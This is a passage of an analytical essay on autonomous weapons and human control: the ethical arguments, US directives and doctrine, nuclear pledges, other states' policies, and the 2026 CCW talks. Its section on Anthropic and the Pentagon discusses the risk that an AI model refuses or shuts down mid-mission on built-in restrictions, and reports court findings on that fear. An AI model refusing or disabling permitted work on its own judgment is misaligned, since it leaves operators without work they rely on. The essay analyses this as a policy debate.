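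They take their main example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who quotes George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

Shany and Shereshevsky argue that such moments matter to both attacker and target, because the attacker keeps some authorship of his actions and the target can hope that his fate isn't settled. They also fear a change of scale, because armies of machines could constantly use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

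Even if Arkin's claim were true, it would not answer this argument, because its proponents already assume, for the sake of argument, that machines would obey the law at least as well as people. Relying on choice rather than compassion also weakens the usual objection that soldiers feel hatred as well as pity, but does not remove it. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with lawful targets, soldiers spare 20 people but also murder five civilians in anger, while machines spare nobody and murder nobody. The soldiers kill 985 people, five of them unlawfully, and the machines kill 1,000, all lawfully. The value of choice alone does not settle which outcome is better.

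Military planners will object that requiring human approval slows attacks. Suppose a mobile launcher drives away five minutes after firing, and a missile needs three minutes to reach it. If a person approves the attack within one minute, the missile arrives in time. If approval takes three minutes, the launcher escapes and can fire at a city again the next day. An enemy can also jam the link between the person and the weapon. Some of the people killed as a result of these delays would be civilians, and their lives count as much as the life of an enemy soldier whom a person might choose to spare.

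Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, that gain could outweigh the loss of choice, but they want states to make a strong case for it before using such weapons. They also require less than the objection assumes, since an operator must be able to intervene at some point during the engagement, but not necessarily at the last second. A drone operator who marks a truck just before the signal fails has had the chance to leave it alone. Delay therefore matters most against targets that soon move, and much less in planned strikes on buildings.

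They also accept that their argument would be weaker if a weapon were programmed to hold fire in some cases where the law allowed an attack, though they see few signs that any state plans to build one. Even then, programmers would have written the rules for holding fire in advance, so it isn't clear that anyone would be choosing to show mercy.

Their treatment of targeting software is less convincing. They hold that the formal ability to refuse is enough, even if soldiers usually defer to the machine. By that standard, an operator who sees only the words "missile launcher" and a button has the choice that matters. But Orwell held his fire because of what he saw, and this operator sees nothing about the people on the ground that could be a reason to refuse. If the freedom to refuse is meant to protect anyone, the person deciding needs some idea of who will die. That person also needs permission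 to act on it, because an order can require an attack that the law merely allows.

### A bunker, a warship and a person

The consequences of these disagreements depend on the weapon. The first of three examples is a cruise missile with no data link that flies to a military bunker that a commander has approved as a target. The second is an anti-ship missile that searches a stretch of sea and attacks any warship of one enemy class. The third is a drone that searches a town and attacks people who fit the profile of an armed fighter. The verdicts below are inferences from the arguments.

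| Argument | Missile to the bunker | Missile searching for warships | Drone attacking people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgement | Acceptable, if the judgement about the bunker still holds at impact | Acceptable only if the commander has good information about the other ships in the area | Unacceptable, unless the drone can judge each person's status or the commander already knows it |
| Responsibility | Acceptable, because people chose the target | Acceptable, if the missile is predictable | Doubtful, because nobody can predict whom it will attack |
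| Dignity | Acceptable | Unclear | Unacceptable |
| Freedom to hold fire | Acceptable, because people could decline until launch | Unacceptable, unless the benefits are large | Unacceptable, unless the benefits are very large |

None of the four arguments rules out the missile sent to the bunker. The commander may still have approved the strike using wrong or outdated information, and an objection to autonomy alone does not address that.

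The warship is a difficult case for anyone who objects on grounds of dignity to reducing a human being to data. The missile's target profile describes a ship and contains no data about the people aboard, who may number 200. It would be strange if killing 200 people through the profile of a ship were more respectful than killing one through the profile of a person. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the ship is a military object and that its crew know they are serving aboard a target. This reply has a little force, but the same is true of soldiers in a tank, and perhaps of soldiers in uniform.

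The objections to letting a weapon decide whether to strike are strongest for a drone targeting people in a town. A warship generally remains a lawful target until its crew surrenders or abandons it, but a person's status can change in seconds, as when a fighter drops his rifle or a wounded man stops moving. A civilian may carry a gun to guard his sheep, and a sensor may detect the gun and the posture but not the reason for them.

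People who oppose this drone only on legal grounds should accept it if engineers eventually show that it makes these judgements reliably, but people who oppose it on grounds of dignity would still object unless it saved far more lives. The two groups can therefore campaign for the same ban today while disagreeing about whether it should ever be lifted.

### Whether the law already requires a human decision

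Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that, without a specific agreement, it is hard to claim that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban can try two other routes.

The Martens clause, which is more than a century old, leaves people under the protection of "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. Lawyers disagree about whether it can create new prohibitions or only help to interpret existing rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar argument in 2009, deriving a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets, from the general principles of humanity and military necessity. Important states and commentators largely rejected it. Shany and Shereshevsky also warn that governments could use general principles to opposite effect, by citing military necessity to justify more harm.

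The other route is human rights law. In its General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. Humanitarian law normally takes priority on the battlefield, but Shany and Shereshevsky argue that it does not address whether being killed by a machine violates human dignity, and that human rights law can fill this gap, as some scholars say it does for privacy.

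Shany and Heyns were both members of the committee when it adopted the comment, so this argument comes partly from people who helped write the text. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that the committee raised difficult questions without settling them, and that states may not accept their reading. The right to life also isn't absolute, so a weapon that complied with humanitarian law better than people do might still pass the test. Current law seems to require human judgement about attacks, but it contains no clear general rule that a person must make the final selection.

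### What people in nine countries think

The reference to "public conscience" gives opinion surveys a possible role in the law. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the paper in early 2026, with 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), and how much they agreed with several principles.

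The table gives the average ratings for two of the uses and for the principle that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. The autonomous system in the question was a "defence system" that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield "without human intervention".

| Country | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
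|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People in these countries also agreed strongly with a principle that seems to forbid such a system.

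The wording may explain some of this. People who read about a defence system and "enemy units" may have imagined it shooting down drones or destroying tanks rather than hunting individuals. Jungherr and colleagues think that a question about an offensive weapon would probably have shown a stronger link between moral objections and opposition to its use. Endorsing a principle is also easier than applying it when doing so might make your own side lose a battle. Many people also had no settled view. In France, 904 respondents rated the principle but only 674 rated the autonomous system.

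Belief in the general benefits of AI was the strongest predictor of support for the six uses, followed by willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, but it predicted lower support for the autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared an enemy would have it first. These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show what caused anyone's opinion.

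The survey is better evidence of unease about machines that kill by themselves than of public demand for a ban. A court that used it to measure the public conscience could cite one column of the table for a prohibition and another against it. Courts are unlikely to base a prohibition on an opinion poll in any case, because international law comes mainly from what states agree to and do. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that even a long series of UN General Assembly resolutions against nuclear weapons showed deep concern but did not establish that using the weapons was illegal.

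Public opinion has some moral weight, though a majority can't make a bad argument sound, and many past majorities have approved of cruelty in war. Governments kill on their citizens' behalf, so citizens have a reasonable claim to say which methods they will authorise. A reaction shared across very different countries may also point to something a theory has missed. Shany and Shereshevsky treat the common dislike of autonomous weapons this way, as an intuition that needs explaining.

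The people most likely to be targeted by these weapons have at least as strong a claim to a say. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey countries with active war zones, such as Ukraine, and asked whether a military should use such systems rather than how it would feel to be the target.

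## National rules on human judgment in the use of force

International law does not clearly require a person to make the final choice of target, so each government largely decides for itself how much human judgment its forces must use. The United States has probably published more detailed rules than any other major military power. In 2026, however, it rewrote its targeting doctrine without releasing the text, and President Trump ordered changes to its main policy on autonomous weapons.

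### How Directive 3000.09 works

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense, which can change it without asking Congress. The latest public version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Like the 2012 edition, its central rule is that designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define "appropriate". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 edition neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The same is true of the 2023 edition.

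Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. The controls must show operators which actions they have to take and which the weapon will take by itself. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they must check that the main safety features still work.

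Under these rules, designers are supposed to build an interface that lets operators make informed decisions, so a weapon whose screen shows only the words "missile launcher" and a button would be hard to defend. Designers are also supposed to use data that the relevant staff can audit. The department accepts that some attacks will go wrong. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for an acceptable level.

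An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. Lawyers must have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

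Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

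The last three exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", which broadly means equipment. The directive leaves the exact definition to another publication and doesn't explain how to treat an aircraft or a tank with people inside.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver removes the main check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon, but the general duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgement still apply.

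The decision about whether a weapon needs review may matter more than the waiver. Someone has to record why an exemption applies, but Human Rights Watch complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon is exempt. A working group can advise on that decision, but only if the organisation developing the weapon asks.

Outsiders can't tell how well the process works, because the department has reported hardly any results. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). This could mean that nobody had proposed such a weapon, or that those proposed had received waivers. In January 2023, an official declined to tell Human Rights Watch and other groups whether any weapon had gone through the review.

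### Four weapons under the directive

The table applies the 2023 text to weapons from earlier sections. The department classifies LRASM, the anti-ship missile that can identify a selected ship on its own, as semi-autonomous. The other classifications are inferences from the directive's wording.

| Weapon | Classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| B-2 with satellite-guided bombs | At most semi-autonomous, because people choose the coordinates | No |
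| MQ-9 with a Hellfire | The directive doesn't cover the missile, because it excludes laser-guided munitions | No |
| LRASM, sent after a ship or group that people have selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| A searching munition such as Harpy, if the United States developed it | Autonomous, because it attacks any radar of a given type | Yes, before development and before fielding |

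Adding a data link to the searching munition would not exempt it. An operator could then watch it and call off an attack, but the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence, and this munition is sent out to find targets.

LRASM's exemption depends on its intended use. If the missile had a mode intended to find and attack any destroyer of a given class, it would lose the exemption, even if crews normally used it against ships they had selected. A commander who used it to hunt for targets this way without approval would break the directive, because commanders may not use a weapon outside its exemption on their own authority.

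Software updates can have the same effect. If engineers gave the MQ-9 a program that looked for vehicles of a certain type and attacked them after the link failed, the aircraft would need two senior approvals, even if it normally flew the same missions as before.

The directive does much less to regulate the choice of targets before launch. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab seem to have flown to coordinates people had approved, which would make them semi-autonomous at most. The directive doesn't cover Maven, the software that recommended the site, because Maven isn't a weapon. The armed forces could therefore have fully complied with the directive and still attacked the school. Rules that would prevent such mistakes have to apply to databases, target reviews and staffing.

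### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The armed forces' joint targeting doctrine does cover those earlier decisions. The public knows the April revision only from Bloomberg's account, which NDTV republished. Officials had also updated the doctrine in September 2024, but the latest public edition is from 2018.

According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the text warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tools their staff use.

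Bloomberg called the document the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The same day, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. He said it would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

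These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The Pentagon described present practice, while the new chapter concerns the future. A passage about what the armed forces "may" need doesn't authorise any weapon, and Directive 3000.09 already allowed autonomous weapons that pass review. But the Pentagon's assurance goes further than its written policy. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and officials could stop following this practice without breaking any published rule. Nobody has explained publicly which decisions are "critical".

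The change from initiating attacks to monitoring them would also matter in itself, because an officer who did nothing would then allow an attack, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, instead of preventing it. A commander could reduce this danger by having the system wait for approval whenever civilians might be present, but Bloomberg's account mentions no such rule.

### Memorandum 11 and the directive's update

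On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, usually called Memorandum 11, directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

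The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear in the memorandum. The closest requirement is that AI must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition without anyone approving its individual attacks. The department may still keep the older wording, because the memorandum sets general policy for many kinds of AI and leaves the details of weapons to the directive.

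Commentators disagreed about what to expect. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the call for updated policies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the directive's definitions needed only an update.

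The deadline was 3 September. As of early December 2026, no updated text appears to be public. The department may be late, or it may have issued the new version without releasing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine, so nobody outside the government can be sure that the 2023 rules still apply.

The department is reorganising to field drones faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and officials aim to have it working by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to rapidly build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces.

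A Senate committee has proposed something similar in Section 917 of its defence bill for the 2027 financial year. The section would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October, only the Senate version of the bill included the provision. The command would matter for human control because Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on testing, and a command under pressure to deliver drones quickly might test them less thoroughly. However, the services already do much of their own testing, and a separate Pentagon office sets standards for it under the 2023 directive.

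### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

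In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 financial year, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy statement is law, but it sets no penalty.

The promises differ in how much of the process they cover. Suppose software analyses radar data and reports that 200 missiles are approaching. No officer checks the report, the President orders a launch and missile crews carry out the order. People made the decision and acted on it, so this would seem to satisfy both the statement with China and the principle in the act. It would probably break the 2022 pledge, because a warning of attack is critical to informing the decision. The 2022 wording is better, since a president with minutes to respond has little chance of discovering that a warning is false.

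In October 2024, the Biden administration turned this pledge into an instruction to government agencies. A framework that accompanied its National Security Memorandum 25 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the same set of actions. It also required risk checks for other high-impact uses of AI. Trump's Memorandum 11 rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework.

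The repeal therefore seems to have removed the clearest standing order against automating the analysis that informs a nuclear decision. It didn't change the act of Congress or formally withdraw the 2022 review or the statement with China, although a new administration can abandon either of the last two. The June memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons. It ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both within 90 days, and either could contain a replacement for the repealed order. There is no public evidence that the administration plans to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

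In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House sponsored the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one, but Congress did not pass it. A spending ban is harder for a president to ignore than a policy statement, but courts and officials would still have had to decide what "meaningful" control requires of a commander who relies on automated warnings.

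### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain's policy leaves similar room for interpretation to the American one, although it sounds stricter. In 2022, the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". It opposed weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement throughout their life cycle. It also said that people could exercise control by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Under the second option, a munition that searches for targets might be acceptable if a commander limited its area, time and targets. This resembles the assurance about parameters that Article 36 criticised in 2013.

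China doesn't appear to have published an internal rule comparable to Directive 3000.09. Its diplomats have called for human control over weapons, but in a 2018 paper they defined unacceptable weapons narrowly. Such a weapon would be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban on weapons with all five features wouldn't cover Harpy, which doesn't learn from experience. China could therefore support such a ban and still develop most of the weapons that worry campaigners.

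In 2022, Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for weapons that use AI. Russian officials say that people must remain responsible for using force, but that each state should choose its own form of control. Outsiders have little evidence of how Russian commanders apply this. Russia also doesn't appear to have publicly pledged, as the United States, Britain and France have, to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions. That omission is more troubling because of the doubts about how Perimeter works.

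Israel says humans exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, from development to use, but it has published no equivalent of the American review process. Harpy, which an Israeli company makes and exports, is the kind of weapon that would need two senior approvals in the United States, but the public can't see what Israeli officials check before Israeli forces use it.

The American rules look demanding compared with those of other countries, but publishing rules does not show that people follow them. A country could waive its published rules, or carefully apply rules it keeps secret. Publication at least gives critics something specific to ask about, so the uncertainty over the updated directive matters.

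### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies software can also try to limit how armed forces use it. Anthropic, an American company, provided its Claude AI models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the armed forces used them in operations against Iran. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

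On 27 February and 3 March 2026, after negotiations failed, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Anthropic said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The first claim could lapse if the models improve, but the second might not. In court, the company argued that the government had punished it for its views on AI safety. It also said that the Pentagon's blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

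The government argued that a supplier must not be able to decide which lawful missions the armed forces can carry out. Hegseth warned that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces face uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of software they depend on. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

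That last statement suggests that the two sides were arguing about who should set the limit, rather than about a particular weapon. The government's side has a good democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and it would be strange if national defence depended on each supplier's ethical views. A company's refusal also does little to prevent autonomous weapons, because a competitor can sell the Pentagon a model without the restriction.

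But companies generally may decline to sell a product for a use they think unsafe, and Anthropic wasn't claiming power over the armed forces' other suppliers. If Anthropic is right that Claude isn't reliable enough to choose targets, a weapon that relied on it to do so should also fail the tests in Directive 3000.09. A contractual limit would then barely restrict the Pentagon as long as it enforced its own rules. The limit would matter most if officials waived the review or weakened the directive. The government can do both without outside approval, so a limit it can't change alone has some value.

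The danger to operations depends on how the limit works. If a contract excludes autonomous weapons, planners know before a mission that they need other software, but if a model unexpectedly refuses an instruction mid-mission, people could die. Claude's restrictions are partly in the model itself, so the government's concern had some basis. However, a supplier that announces its restrictions in advance poses less risk than one that hides them.

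Two federal courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She struck down one designation, the government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. She wrote that the government's record was "slim".

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from performing authorised national security tasks, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law is concerned with a supplier's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law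 doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar other federal agencies from buying the company's products. The judges did not decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude is reliable enough to guide one.

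Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however. No decision on the request appears to have been public by early December.

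Even a victory might not restore the limits Anthropic wanted. In Memorandum 11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. A supplier might still comply if it wrote a restriction into a contract but couldn't enforce it technically, though probably not if it trained its model to refuse certain missions.

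## Proposals for an international instrument

Governments can weaken their own rules on autonomous weapons unilaterally, which is one of the main arguments for an international agreement. Diplomats have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to work on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

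### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most governments and campaigners who want a treaty favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban the autonomous weapons that they consider unacceptable in any circumstances, and the second would allow the rest under certain conditions. A ban on all autonomous weapons would include the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and few navies would give up those guns. A treaty that only regulated autonomous weapons might allow a drone to search a town for people to kill.

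The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the first tier to ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict and limit, and to ban weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests wording for the second ban, under which states could not develop or use an autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people. A missile that searches for tanks would remain legal, even though it kills their crews.

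The Red Cross gives three reasons for the second ban. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, wounded soldiers or soldiers trying to surrender. It fears that police forces would use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. It also expects some to reach armed groups and criminals. The first reason depends on what sensors can recognise, so better technology could weaken it, but cheaper and more capable weapons would make the other two more pressing. The ban is probably hardest to justify at a fenced military border that only soldiers are likely to approach, though even there a soldier may be trying to surrender.

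Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews. The proposed ban on weapons without meaningful control seems to go further than the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. For example, users could predict the behaviour of a weapon that reliably destroyed every army truck on a road for a month, but nobody would be judging the individual attacks. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Group of Governmental Experts that people can be accountable only if they have meaningful control, and that users need a "functional understanding" of the weapon.

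### The case that existing law is enough

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for further preventive restrictions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but thinks the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript, records the meeting.

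The United States has long preferred a non-binding text. In 2021 it proposed a code of conduct, which received little support, according to Human Rights Watch. The American delegation argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In March 2026 the delegation reportedly objected to the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

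The best argument against a new ban is that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. This makes it unlawful to use an autonomous weapon among civilians if it can't distinguish them from soldiers. A new ban could lead to more civilian deaths if it also covered weapons that make this distinction better than people do.

General rules leave each government to decide how they apply. Two armies that both promise to take feasible precautions could set very different limits on how long a weapon may search, such as ten minutes or all day. At the September meeting, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". States have added specific rules before. In 1995, CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although lawyers disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited them.

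### The text of 4 September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains a "set of elements" for an instrument but leaves open whether it should be binding. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the result as an agreement among all 128 parties on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use.

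The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text*, a draft from December 2025, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some observers wanted it to require people to always retain such control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. When the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the final report, he described a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, with details of how people exercise them. The Turkish delegation used the same words in the Group's last session before adoption, and neither speaker called the control "meaningful".

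The Red Cross had urged states to keep four specific measures that the July draft listed under this requirement. Türkiye stated for the record that, under its reading of the fourth, a weapon may still act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised, including to navigate and protect itself, and that the text does not require "constant direct human control". It also said that the references to control create no new legal standards. If other governments adopt this reading, a commander could satisfy the requirement by setting limits before launch, much as British ministers argued in 2013, but the control would mean little unless those limits were tight.

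The definition is stricter than the American one in at least one respect. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what they are intended to do. In the session recorded by the United Nations, In den Bosch said that the Group had rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function, adding, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." A missile like Brimstone, which can follow a laser or choose a vehicle itself, would therefore seem to be an autonomous weapon even when a crew uses the laser.

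The definition makes an exception for a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained this phrase much as Directive 3000.09 does, as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, not merely a class of targets. The exception therefore covers LRASM when it is sent after a formation the crew has identified, but not when it is sent to hunt any destroyer of a given class. It is less clear whether the exception covers a missile capable of both uses when a crew uses it only for the first.

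The Group also dropped some rules that campaigners and several governments wanted. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch removed this paragraph a day before adoption, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The Red Cross complained in August that the text no longer limited autonomous weapons to certain kinds of military target and did not ban targeting people.

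The text is modest, and its supporters and opponents can interpret its sentence about control differently. But Russia and the United States, which both resist a treaty, joined a consensus on a definition based on what weapons can do, and future negotiators will be able to hold them to it.

### The Review Conference in November

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

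Support for a treaty had grown. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, 42 states had said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. Stop Killer Robots reported that more than 70 had done so by August 2026. Around 100 states backed binding rules at the conference, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, forcing the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

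The talks ended on 21 November. Members gave the Group of Governmental Experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in *The Guardian*, said that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the United States had looked for a compromise. It listed China, Iran, and European and NATO states as willing to accept a new protocol, but not all European states can have been willing, because it also listed Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a new binding law. China's support may also be more limited than it appears, because China defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly in 2018.

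Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. But the new mandate goes further than the one from the 2021 Review Conference, which told the experts to spend ten days considering proposals and "possible measures". The Group now has to produce an instrument, but a country that opposes binding rules can withhold its consent again in 2028.

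### Negotiating outside the CCW

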